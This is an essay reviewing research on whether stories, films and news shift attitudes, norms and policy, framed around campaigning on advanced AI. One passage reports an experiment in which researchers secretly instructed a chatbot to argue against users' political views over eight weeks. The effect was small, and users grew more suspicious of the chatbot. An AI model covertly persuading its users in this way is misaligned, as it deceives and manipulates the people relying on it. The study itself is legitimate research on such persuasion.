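An effect of 0.28 on attitudes is about 7 points on the same scale. Perceived norms matter at least as much as attitudes for the Overton window, and the average effect on norms is close to zero. Only eight studies measured norms, though, and the interval around that average is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on attitudes. Someone who watches a film alone in a laboratory also has little reason to think the neighbours have seen it. A widely discussed hit might change norms more, but these experiments didn't test that.

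The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories, 0.28 online and 0.11 in field experiments, which take place in ordinary settings. The field effect equals about 3 points, and its interval includes zero. Cox's viewers watch at home and can stop at any time, so the field figure is probably the best guide to a series like *Ada*.

Stories designed to change minds did no better than ordinary entertainment (0.23 against 0.24). Rahmani and colleagues warn that researchers tested the two kinds on different topics and in different settings. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a studio that aims to change minds will influence people more than a commercial one. The experiments offer few examples of stories that changed people's broad values. Attitudes changed mostly on the specific issue in the plot, so a drama about a runaway AI system might increase support for controls on AI without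 making viewers more cautious about technology in general.

### Stories against plain accounts

Most of these figures come from comparing a story with no message or with an unrelated programme. A story can do better in these comparisons simply because it contains facts, and a leaflet with the same facts might do equally well. Cox told 80,000 Hours that stories are "the best way" to bring strange ideas into the Overton window. To test that claim, researchers have to compare stories with other formats that convey the same information.

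Rahmani and colleagues found 14 such comparisons. The average advantage for stories was 0.23, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60. For attitudes, the advantage was 0.44, with an interval so wide (−0.54 to 1.43) that the estimate is almost uninformative. For beliefs, the advantage was 0.01.

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found a firmer result in another set of 14 studies. Immediately after exposure, a single story had an advantage of 0.14 over a non-story (interval 0.05 to 0.24). If a plain explainer raised support for a ban on superintelligence from 40 to 44 out of 100, a story with that advantage would raise it to between 47 and 48. Stories did better on attitudes and intentions but not on beliefs. Twelve of the studies concerned health. One of the 14 was Appel and Richter's, in which the control group read part of an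 unrelated novel, so it compared two stories. For fictional stories alone, the advantage was 0.07, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Whether stories persuade people more than statistics do depends on what researchers measure. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that narratives significantly raised people's sense of risk, especially as video, and their intention to act. Statistics affected attitudes under some conditions, and more strongly when they were about the local area. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had a stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had a stronger effect on intentions. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Itani, Saini and colleagues, 2020), a review of 61 papers,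 found that anecdotes are more persuasive than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat or one to themselves. Losing control of AI would be a severe threat, but many people may not feel it as one.

In an experiment on climate narratives, Banerjee and Momsen (2025) found that an unscientific style changed beliefs more than a scientific one, but neither style nor content significantly changed what people did for the environment.

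A story can also produce less support than a list. Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024), in *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, asked 1,309 British adults whether they would license an invented drug. Some read bullet points about its benefits and risks, and others read the same information as a first-person account by someone looking into the drug for a friend with the disease. Average support was 63.1 out of 100 after the bullet points and 58.4 after the story (*d* = 0.18). The story's readers found it more immersive and remembered slightly more, but they didn't see it as a stronger attempt to persuade them.

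Freeman and colleagues wanted a balanced story that would persuade nobody. Its readers rated the drug's benefits the same as the list's readers did, but rated its risks higher. The researchers suspect an unintended difference in wording. The list mentioned a "significant difference in the risk of blindness", while the story called blindness a serious side effect, which is easier to understand. But their memory test doesn't fit this explanation. According to the published figures, 34.4% of the story's readers wrongly answered that nobody had reported blindness, compared with 27.5% of the list's readers. Perhaps a friend's illness made the risks feel more real. Either way, a writer who wants a story to leave the audience undecided, as Cox does, may still sway them unintentionally.

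None of the comparisons that Rahmani and colleagues pooled let people choose whether to watch, so they don't measure whether stories attract a larger audience, which may be their main advantage. If a film and a lecture each move their audience by 3 points, and ten times as many people choose the film, the film has ten times the total effect. Participants tend to enjoy stories more than equivalent plain messages, which fits Cox's experience with her series about a demon. But enjoying a film in an experiment doesn't show that people would choose it over other things they could watch, such as football.

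### How far to trust the averages

Journals may prefer striking results, which would make the average effect in published studies too high. Researchers look for this publication bias by checking whether small studies report bigger effects than large ones, as they would if journals had rejected small studies with weak results. Rahmani and colleagues found essentially no such pattern. Oschatz and Marker also found none, but they caution that experts disagree about which test to use.

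Small samples are a problem even without publication bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.14, an experiment needs about 800 people in each of two groups. The 14 studies that Oschatz and Marker pooled averaged about 200 people. An experiment of that size could easily find, by chance, that stories persuade less than leaflets or much more. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) examines 17 meta-analyses, partly to check whether the original studies were large enough. A few large experiments would be more useful than another meta-analysis of the same small studies.

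When it was unclear which way a story should move people, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the effect without its sign, which probably raised their average. For example, two experiments with effects of −0.1 and 0.1 average zero, but they average 0.1 if the minus sign is dropped. The size of the increase depends on how many findings they treated this way. This matters particularly for fiction, because novelists often leave their message open.

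### How long the effects last

Appel and Richter reported that fiction's effect on readers' beliefs grows over time. In their experiment, 58 people read a 19-page story about a student whose friends and family stage his kidnapping. The characters make factual claims in passing, half of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. A control group of 23 read part of an unrelated novel. Half the participants rated the claims immediately and half about two weeks later. On a nine-point scale, people who had read a false claim agreed with the truth less than the control group did, by 0.34 points immediately and 0.61 points after the delay.

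Harms's mistake about who owns Disney World may be an everyday example of the same thing. But only 29 story readers answered at each time point. Growth in the gap between true and false claims was statistically significant, but chance could easily explain the growth for false claims taken alone. The claims also concerned matters few people care about, unlike a proposal to ban a technology.

Later evidence mostly suggests that the effects fade. Rahmani and colleagues pooled experiments and found an average effect of 0.27 when researchers measured it immediately and 0.20 when they waited at least a week. Those averages come largely from different studies, so they can't show how fast an effect fades. Nearly all the experiments that measured outcomes more than once found a decline, although some effects were still detectable after more than a year.

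Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories over plain accounts was 0.16 after a delay, about the same as at the start. This gap can stay the same while both effects fade, so the finding doesn't show that the effects of stories last. For example, if a story's effect fell from 0.30 to 0.20 and a leaflet's fell from 0.16 to 0.06, the gap would be 0.14 both times. Oschatz and Marker think both effects probably erode together as people take in other media.

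The advantage may also shrink over time. The delays ranged from one day to 180, and in a separate analysis the advantage was smaller after longer delays. Oschatz and Marker describe the coefficient, −0.002, as close to zero. But if it is the change per day, as their description implies, the advantage falls by about 0.12 over two months, which is most of it.

### Absorption, objections and characters

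Transportation, the field's best-known theory of how stories persuade, accounts for little of the difference between stories and plain accounts. Oschatz and Marker estimated that stories raised transportation by 0.21, and that each unit of transportation raised persuasion by only 0.05. Multiplying the two gives an effect through transportation of about 0.01, compared with 0.13 by other routes. After a delay, the effect through transportation was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate is rough because few of the studies measured transportation, but it counts against transportation as the main process.

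The evidence that stories change attitudes through identification is suggestive. Rahmani and colleagues found somewhat larger effects on prejudice than on other subjects, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. If stories do work through identification, a policy not obviously tied to particular people, such as a limit on computing power, will be hard to promote through fiction unless a writer finds someone whose life depends on it.

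An attempt to persuade can succeed without being hidden, although stories are supposed to reduce counterarguing by hiding the attempt. In the chatbot experiment described below, many people changed their minds even though they could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

### The As-If Machine

The best recent test of psychological closeness had participants write the stories themselves. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that helps people imagine their own lives under a different policy. It works in four steps:

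1. The participant answers questions about their circumstances and routines.
2. A language model writes a realistic opening in which the event reaches that person.
3. It forecasts the consequences for them and turns these into a plot, which the participant doesn't see.
4. The participant continues the story in the first person for six or seven minutes, while the system suggests short continuations to accept or ignore.

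The researchers tested it in two experiments with American adults. The first, with 1,007 people, concerned science funding. Participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second, with 894 people, concerned a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Each experiment had a comparison group that read a fixed story on the same subject. The science story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, and the satellite story was a scenario from a NATO workshop. Another group used the same writing system for an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

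The table gives the differences in SDs. The last column comes from subtracting one published difference from the other.

| Outcome | Co-written story against fixed story | Co-written story against unrelated writing | Fixed story against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Closeness, satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
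| Attitudes, satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Writing about their own lives made both issues feel much closer to participants, by nearly the same amount, but it changed attitudes substantially only on satellites. When asked how likely they were to vote against a candidate who had cut satellite security, co-writers averaged 71.6 out of 100, readers of the fixed story 62.1, and people who wrote about something unrelated 57.7. On science funding, the difference between co-writers and the unrelated-writing group was small enough to be due to chance.

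The fixed stories are closer to what a film-maker can offer, since a film can't be tailored to each viewer with details such as their commute. These stories made the issues feel closer by about half a standard deviation but barely changed attitudes. A film about advanced AI could likewise make people feel that the subject concerns them without changing which policies they support.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think the results differed between topics because people had firmer opinions about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to it, compared with 0.7% for satellites. Participants also mentioned their existing views about twice as often in the science experiment. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary how firm people's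 opinions were, and they changed the questions between experiments. The science experiment measured attitudes with two items. One asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and a story about a future cut gives little reason to revise that answer. The satellite experiment used seven items about importance, spending and voting. Better questions could explain part of the difference.

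Within each experiment, co-writing tended to have more effect on people who were less familiar with the topic, which is consistent with the comparison between topics. Among people who rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7, co-writing raised support by 0.32 compared with the fixed story. It had no effect among everyone else. On satellites, the effects were 0.68 among the less familiar group and 0.47 among everyone else. That difference is less reliable, because formal tests confirmed it only when co-writing was compared with unrelated writing. These results support Cox's belief that stories have the most influence on subjects people haven't thought about.

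The researchers also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. In the science experiment, co-writing raised closeness by 0.80 SDs compared with unrelated writing, and each extra SD of closeness was associated with about 0.41 more support. Multiplying these gives an effect of 0.33 through closeness. But the total effect was only 0.10, so the analysis implies that something else about co-writing reduced support by 0.23.

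One possible explanation, which some participants described, is that they became so involved in their own medical predicament that they stopped thinking about science funding as a policy. Another is that the 0.41 overstates the effect of closeness. The researchers assigned people to write stories, but they couldn't assign them to feel close to an issue. Someone who already cares about science may both feel close to it and support it, without the first causing the second. They also measured closeness and attitudes at the same time, so they can't show which came first. They calculate that the science result would disappear if some unmeasured trait produced a correlation of about 0.40 between the two.

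The fixed stories also suggest that feeling close to an issue is probably not enough to change what people support. If closeness changed attitudes at the rates the researchers observed, the fixed story about science should have raised support by about 0.18 and the one about satellites by about 0.32. The actual differences were −0.06 and 0.12. Having participants work out the consequences for themselves may have mattered too, but the experiments didn't test personalisation and writing separately.

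Absorption in the story, or transportation, explained almost none of the effect by itself. More absorbed participants did hold more supportive attitudes, but co-writing was more absorbing than the fixed story only because it made the issue feel closer. People who disliked AI responded about as much as people who liked it, and those who accepted more of the AI's suggestions were no more persuaded.

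Details made the stories vivid but also harder for some participants to believe. The 14-month wait helped some imagine the problem, while others thought it unrealistic. One called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Each date or death toll in a scenario about AI carries the same risk, because a reader who rejects one detail may dismiss the rest. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the task, so nobody knows whether the new attitudes lasted a week.

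### Whether repetition is enough

These experiments give mixed support to Cox's claim that repeated portrayals make an idea acceptable. Mere exposure would predict the small gap between stories and plain accounts, since both make an idea familiar. But people generally move towards a story's message. For example, participants who imagined a satellite attack wanted more protection from such attacks rather than becoming more accepting of them.

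The closest thing to a test of repetition used a chatbot rather than stories. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use over eight weeks. For one group, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a final chat about autumn.

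Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on payments of $1,500 a month, covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect built up. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted chances had more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no more.

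This counts against the idea that brief mentions add up, but it is a weak test of Cox's claim. The chatbot had trouble finding openings to raise the subject, so it came up only two or three times per user on average, and never for 40% of them. The chatbot also argued against what people already believed, while Cox imagines stories that make an unfamiliar idea feel ordinary. And the researchers asked whether people supported a basic income, not whether they thought it respectable to discuss. A proper test would randomly assign people to see one, five or 20 stories in which a policy appears, then ask whether a politician could reasonably propose it.

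The covert messages were rare, but that doesn't fully explain why they had so little effect. Among people who had at least one covert conversation because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. Length may explain more of the gap, since the sentences that mentioned basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably also matters, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while most covert mentions were days or weeks old. In a side experiment, an effect on attitudes to social media fell from 0.17 to 0.10 in three weeks.

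Velez and colleagues also found that users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. Harris's Trojan horse could provoke a similar reaction, although a chatbot's habit of returning to basic income is probably easier to notice than a theme in a television drama. The open conversation changed people's views about ten times as much as the covert one, even though they noticed the persuasion far more. However, they were taking part in a paid survey, and few people would seek out such a conversation themselves.

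## What films, broadcasts and news stories have changed outside the laboratory

In most experiments on stories, researchers choose what people watch and question them soon afterwards. In ordinary life people pick their own films, argue about them and read reviews of ones they never see. These differences may help explain why Rahmani and colleagues found smaller average effects in ordinary settings than in laboratories. But in ordinary life a film can also influence people who only hear about it, or make a subject feel normal to raise at work, and laboratories can't easily reproduce those effects.

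Such effects are hard to measure because a national release reaches the whole country at once, which leaves nobody to compare the audience with. Researchers have partly solved this by comparing places near a cinema with places further away, giving different radio dramas to different villages, or randomly choosing the week in which a group of news outlets covers a subject.

### *An Inconvenient Truth*

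Al Gore's documentary about climate change opened across the United States on 2 June 2006. Cox told 80,000 Hours that there is "kind of no example bigger" and described two studies of the film. In one, purchases of carbon offsets rose near cinemas that showed it. In the other, mentions of the film in The New York Times were "the third most significant predictor" of changes in American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010.

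The offset study, *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011), used records from Carbonfund, a non-profit whose customers typically pay about $100 to compensate for a year of their own emissions by funding projects such as reforestation. The film's distributor gave Jacobsen a list of the 1,389 postal areas where the film had played, and he compared the change in purchases within 10 miles of those areas with the change further away.

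In June and July 2006, purchases in the nearby areas rose by about 50% relative to the others (45% to 63%, depending on the statistical method). The rise tended to be larger closer to a cinema, as we would expect if people bought offsets because they had seen the film. Purchases in the two sets of areas followed similar trends before the release and after the film left cinemas, so it is hard to think of another cause.

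The effect was close to zero by October. Most offsets covered a year, so a better test of persistence is whether buyers bought again in June and July 2007. Jacobsen found no sign that they did, but Carbonfund sent no reminder when an offset expired, so some buyers may have forgotten rather than lost interest.

The effect was also tiny, at 182 extra offsets, worth about $16,000. Jacobsen calculates that if every other seller had the same increase, the film cancelled out a year of carbon dioxide from about 5,500 of the country's more than 100 million households. Cox described the comparison correctly but did not mention how few offsets were involved or how quickly the effect faded.

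People who pay to see a film about climate change probably care about the climate already. Jacobsen checked whether the film had less effect in conservative areas. The estimated effect was, if anything, larger there, though the difference could be due to chance. This only slightly eases the concern, because the buyers in conservative areas may have been liberals.

His method also can't detect effects that occurred everywhere at once. Gore's television interviews reached people both near cinemas and far from them, so any effect of the interviews cancels out of the comparison. That matters because, according to the other study Cox cited, the effect came from the publicity.

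In that study, the sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys, with 84,086 respondents, into a quarterly index of how serious a threat Americans considered climate change. According to *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), a summary from Jenkins's university, the index stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005. It climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007 and fell below 45 by the end of 2008. After a brief rise in 2009, it returned to where it had started.

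The sociologists tested whether the index rose and fell with factors such as extreme weather, scientific reports, news coverage, votes in Congress and unemployment. They used mentions of the film in The New York Times as one of their measures of advocacy. Concern tended to be higher when there were more mentions, and Planetsave quotes the paper as giving the link a *p*-value of .001 or less, which means that chance alone would rarely produce a link so strong.

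Cox's "third" is harder to confirm. Columbia Journalism Review lists the five most important factors as Democrats' statements, Republicans' votes, unemployment, economic output and, last, mentions of the film, but the order may not be a ranking. The university's summary puts political leaders first and the economy second, and the film would come third if the other four factors were grouped this way. Whatever its rank, a highly significant predictor isn't necessarily a large influence, because significance means only that chance is unlikely to explain the result.

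The bigger weakness is that the researchers used well over a dozen measures to explain only 36 quarters of data, covering nine years. The film also drew attention at a favourable time, when the economy was growing and prominent Republicans such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate legislation. Statistics can't cleanly separate influences that coincide. Newspapers may also mention a film more often because their readers are already worried.

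Brulle gives the film considerable credit. In an interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), he said that it had raised concern by driving media coverage, and that the size of the cinema audience hadn't mattered. Jenkins emphasised that coverage mostly followed what politicians and advocates were saying. Both accounts can be true, since Gore was a former vice president and an advocate, but they suggest that an equally good film by an unknown director would have had much less effect.

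Polls from the time support the idea that the film's influence, if it was large, came mostly from publicity. Jacobsen cites Pew Research Center figures in which the share of Americans who thought human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006. If 2% of people saw the film, a figure he uses as an illustration, and it converted every one of them, the share would have risen by 2 points. The other 7 points must have come from people who hadn't seen it or from ordinary variation between polls.

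Attention of this kind can also divide people. The Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) notes that the gap between Democrats and Republicans widened on a range of questions in the two years after the film's release. Joe Romm, a climate commentator, disputed that the film was to blame. The timing alone doesn't show whether it was, because Republicans in Congress began voting against environmental measures more often in 2008, which could also have divided the public. If Laura Marsh is right that each party's voters have their own Overton window, a film presented by a former Democratic presidential candidate could widen one and narrow the other. A film about superintelligence would run the same risk if a party politician became its public face.

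An opinion article on Common Dreams (2009) argued that Al Gore had probably influenced elites much more than the public, noting that about two-thirds of Americans had told pollsters for nearly two decades that global warming was happening. According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, researchers who questioned cinema-goers and students found that they knew more and were more willing to cut their emissions after watching Gore's film, An Inconvenient Truth, but a follow-up a month later found little change in what they did.

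### Radio drama and perceived norms

The makers of *An Inconvenient Truth* hoped to persuade viewers of facts. Entertainment-education is drama made both to entertain and to change a belief or behaviour, and it can instead show what ordinary people do. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions*, by Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, pooled 39 controlled studies on health, the most common subject of such drama. It found the largest effects on knowledge and on people's confidence that they could act. A field experiment in Rwanda produced a different pattern.

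Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested *New Dawn*, a radio soap opera that a charity produced ten years after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. In the story, two fictional communities fall out over land and government favours until one attacks the other. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace.

Paluck matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to hear *New Dawn*. The other heard a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, research assistants visited each community and played four 20-minute episodes to the 40 adults taking part, who listened together, as Rwandans usually do.

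The drama did little to change what listeners believed. Its writers wanted to teach, for example, that bystanders share responsibility for violence and that traumatised people can recover, but listeners were no more likely than the comparison group to believe the first and slightly less likely to believe the second. The two groups did differ on several statements that Paluck classed as social norms. She estimated that if someone had a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group, hearing the drama would lower it to about 40%.

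| Statement, in outline | Whose view or conduct it concerns | Did *New Dawn* change the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| I advise my children to marry only within our group | The listener's | Yes, fewer agreed |
| It is naive to trust | The listener's | Yes, fewer agreed |
| We should keep quiet when we disagree | People in general, as the listener thinks they should behave | Yes, fewer agreed |
| I should never talk about my painful experiences | The listener's | Yes, fewer agreed |
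| There is mistrust in my community | The neighbours' | No |

Most of these statements are about what listeners do or think is right, so they overlap with personal attitudes. Responses to the one statement that is plainly about other people did not change. The conclusion that norms changed while beliefs did not therefore depends partly on how Paluck sorted the statements.

Her group discussions are better evidence about what people felt able to say. In private, both sets of listeners were about equally likely to agree that their community suffered from mistrust, but *New Dawn* listeners were readier to say so in front of their neighbours. When researchers asked publicly, 7% of comments from *New Dawn* listeners flatly denied the mistrust, compared with 39% from people who had heard the health drama. Paluck also reports changes in open dissent and cooperation. The main weakness is that she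 randomised only six pairs of communities, so one unusual community could affect the results considerably.

Everyone in a listening group also knew that the others had heard the same episodes. Eric Arias tested whether this matters by separating private from public listening in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small indigenous community in southern Mexico. Kumar's *Brief 57* explains that the community had a problem with violence against women, so in 2013 Arias worked with a regional organisation to produce an hour-long audio soap opera set in a similar place. Some residents received it on a CD, and others were invited to hear it together. Arias combined this experiment with a comparison that local circumstances had created, and surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

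He found no evidence that the drama changed listeners' views when they heard it privately. When the transmission was public, listeners became less accepting of violence against women and thought their community less accepting of it. This sometimes happened even when listeners didn't meet. The likely explanation is common knowledge, in which each person knows what the others have heard and knows that they know it too. A husband who hears the drama alone learns only what its writers think, but if he knows the whole town heard it, he may expect his neighbours to disapprove of him if he is violent.

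People who listened in public also became more pessimistic about whether the violence would decline. A drama could likewise make a ban on superintelligence respectable while convincing people that governments will never achieve one. Arias studied one culturally uniform community and didn't randomise every part of the study. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that a series people stream alone, in different months, will change perceived norms as much as a broadcast that everyone knows everyone else watched.

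A larger experiment, described in *Silence Begets Violence* (Green, Wilke and Cooper, 2018), measured behaviour in 112 villages in Uganda, where more than 10,000 people attended screenings that included three short videos about violence against women in the home. Witnesses there often stay silent because neighbours may punish someone they suspect of inventing an accusation. The videos encouraged people to report violence, and the researchers found substantially less violence over the next six months. The effect lasted much longer than the offset purchases did, perhaps because villagers who see one another every day can sustain a new norm.

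Norm change is the closest of these results to a change in the Overton window. If a drama makes voters who already favour a ban on superintelligence willing to say so, politicians can discover that support even if the drama persuaded no one. But villagers can see their own norms change within a year, while a senator would have to notice the change across a whole state and judge that it would survive an opponent's advertisements. The evidence is also thin, because few of the experiments Rahmani and colleagues pooled measured norms, and the average effect on them was positive but not statistically significant.

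### A vast audience for *The Day After*

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched, and nearly everyone knew that everyone else was watching, so the broadcast was public in the way that seems to have mattered in Mexico. Yet surveys before and after the broadcast found little change in viewers' attitudes.

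One plausible reason is that most Americans already dreaded nuclear war, so the film had few people left to persuade. It also showed the horror of an attack without settling which policy would prevent one, so supporters of disarmament and supporters of a stronger deterrent could both feel that it had proved them right. A film in which superintelligence kills everyone might similarly leave some viewers wanting a ban and others wanting their own country to build it first.

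Surveys like these can miss some effects. If publicity changed people's views in the weeks before the broadcast, the first survey came too late to measure that change. Questions about attitudes also wouldn't show whether the subject had become easier to discuss, or whether the film had affected one powerful viewer, as Harris believes it affected President Reagan.

### News articles and public discussion

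The best experiment on public discussion concerns news rather than fiction. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, spent nearly five years persuading American news outlets, most of them small, to let researchers decide when some of their articles appeared. Each of the 35 trials worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion.
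2. Between two and five outlets agreed to write about a specific subject within it.
3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and chose at random the one in which the articles would run.
4. They counted posts on Twitter about the whole policy area in both weeks.

The articles increased the number of posts by 19.4% on the first day, but the effect had faded to about zero by the sixth. Over the week, Americans wrote an average of 13,166 extra posts. That equals 62.7% of one normal day's volume but only 10.4% of the week's, which is the better measure of how much busier the discussion became. About 3,300 more people than usual took part on the first day, so the increase didn't come only from the same enthusiasts posting more.

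The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction the articles favoured. King and colleagues note that the articles may have prompted people who already held those views to speak up, rather than changing anyone's mind. Even that could shift the Overton window if politicians judge opinion partly by what people say in public.

Abortion and immigration were already respectable subjects of debate, so the experiment shows that news can revive a familiar discussion but doesn't show whether it can start one about a strange idea. The researchers mostly chose quiet weeks, when a few articles could stand out. They also counted posts on one platform, whose users weren't typical of voters, and didn't test whether any official responded.

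They put the increase at about a hundredth of the size of the burst of posts that followed a new episode of *Scandal*, a television drama about Washington. Popular stories clearly get people talking, but viewers of *Scandal* could post about its characters without mentioning a policy. A few articles on water rules produce less talk, but more of it is about the rules. Storytellers who want widespread discussion of a policy need journalists to treat the film as an occasion to report on its subject, as they did with *An Inconvenient Truth*.

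News seems to change what people know much more than what they want. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (2025), Anand, King and colleagues recruited visitors to Focus Online, a large German news site, and showed them a copy of its home page. Some saw a true item, for example that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and others saw a false version saying that crime had risen. The researchers corrected the false items immediately afterwards.

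Of the people who saw the true item about crime, 68.5% then answered correctly that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. But the two groups felt about equally safe walking after dark and were about equally likely to want facial recognition allowed in public places. Three further experiments, on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, also had large effects on knowledge and almost none on attitudes or policy preferences.

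The treatment was very slight, since participants saw only a headline and a sentence or two and answered questions as soon as they tried to scroll or click. Some of the policies were only loosely connected to the facts. Someone can learn that crime is falling and still want cameras, either to keep it falling or because they never based their view on crime figures. Similarly, a voter who learns from the news that a company lost control of an AI system might conclude that the company should hire better engineers, unless somebody explains why the incident is a reason for a ban.

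### The arithmetic of reach

These results make it possible to estimate what a film about advanced AI would have to achieve. Let *r* be the share of adults who see it, *v* the average change in viewers' support for a policy, and *s* the change among everyone else. Then:

national change = *r* × *v* + (1 − *r*) × *s*

The table starts with a film that 5% of adults see and that raises viewers' support by 8 points out of 100, then varies these assumptions.

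| Hypothetical film | Share who see it | Change among viewers | Change among others | National change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful cinema release | 5% | 8 points | 0 | 0.4 points |
| Same audience, average effect from field experiments | 5% | 3 points | 0 | 0.15 points |
| Cinema release with heavy news coverage | 5% | 8 points | 1 point | 1.35 points |
| Broadcast that half the country watches | 50% | 8 points | 0 | 4 points |
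| Equally popular broadcast that persuades nobody | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If support rises by one point among people who never see the film, the national average rises by 0.95 points, more than twice what the viewers contribute. This is why Brulle's claim about media coverage matters. A film could also have a real effect that nobody detects. If support varies as much as in the earlier examples, with an SD of 25 points, pollsters would need to survey about 61,000 people before the film and another 61,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.4 points.

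Even a rise of 4 points wouldn't necessarily widen the range of policies that politicians can support. Voters would have to connect the film with a policy, and *An Inconvenient Truth* made this difficult. It ended with a general call to action. Its only specific suggestions appeared during the credits and included changing a light bulb and checking the tyres. Buying an offset fits that advice, but a viewer could follow all of it without expecting anything from Congress.

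People would also have to learn that others now accepted the policy, and legislators would have to hear about it from constituents whose votes they feared losing. If one party adopted the film, the other party's politicians might find the policy riskier to support than before.

Campaigners have little time to use the attention a story brings. In King's trials, the extra discussion ended within a week, and American concern about the climate was back to its old level less than three years after Gore's film came out. Campaigners who hope to use a film about superintelligence would therefore do well to have a drafted bill and a sponsor willing to introduce it before the film opens.

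## Whether policymakers respond to stories

A film that barely moves national opinion could still change policy if it impressed one powerful official, as Harris suggested. But officials are an unusual audience, because people who want something from them write to them all day, and many politicians tell stories to win support themselves. Researchers have run several randomised trials with policymakers, using emails and short written messages instead of films or novels. The evidence on presidents is only anecdotal, and some anecdotes are much better documented than others.

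### An experiment on AI policy

The most relevant trial was about AI. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. The emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December. The researchers randomly varied two features:

- **Content.** Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank.
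- **Framing.** Some emails stressed economic and technological competition, and others stressed ethics and social effects.

There were six versions. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone clicked on the links to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

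Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two worked equally well. In both parties, the ethical framing attracted as much interest as the economic one.

These percentages are relative to the control group. Neither the paper's abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's article for the London School of Economics gives the absolute rates. The table below therefore shows how many offices the increases would represent at three assumed rates, if each kind of content went to a third of the offices, or about 2,430.

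| Assumed engagement in the control group | Offices engaged, control | Offices engaged, expert information | Offices engaged, story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 62 | 65 |
| 5% | 122 | 156 | 163 |
| 10% | 243 | 311 | 326 |

At the lowest rate, stories would have gained the think tank 16 more offices than the control emails, and only three more than the fact sheets. That would still be worthwhile for a campaigner, since a story costs nothing extra to send.

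A click doesn't show how a policymaker will vote, and an aide may have been the one who clicked. The control emails also offered little to anyone curious about AI, so part of the increase may reflect a preference for emails with more substance. The comparison between stories and fact sheets is fairer, and stories had no clear advantage there.

Police had really arrested Williams, and politicians had worried about China for years, so neither story required legislators to take a strange idea seriously. A story about a superintelligence escaping human control might attract more clicks because it is startling, or fewer because it sounds like a film.

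The experiment also took place before most people had used a chatbot. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) reported the main result in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The subject was not entirely new to state legislatures, which considered more than 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithmic tools between 2019 and 2022, according to *How new issues become polarized*. But legislators today hear far more about AI, and a single email competes with more for their attention.

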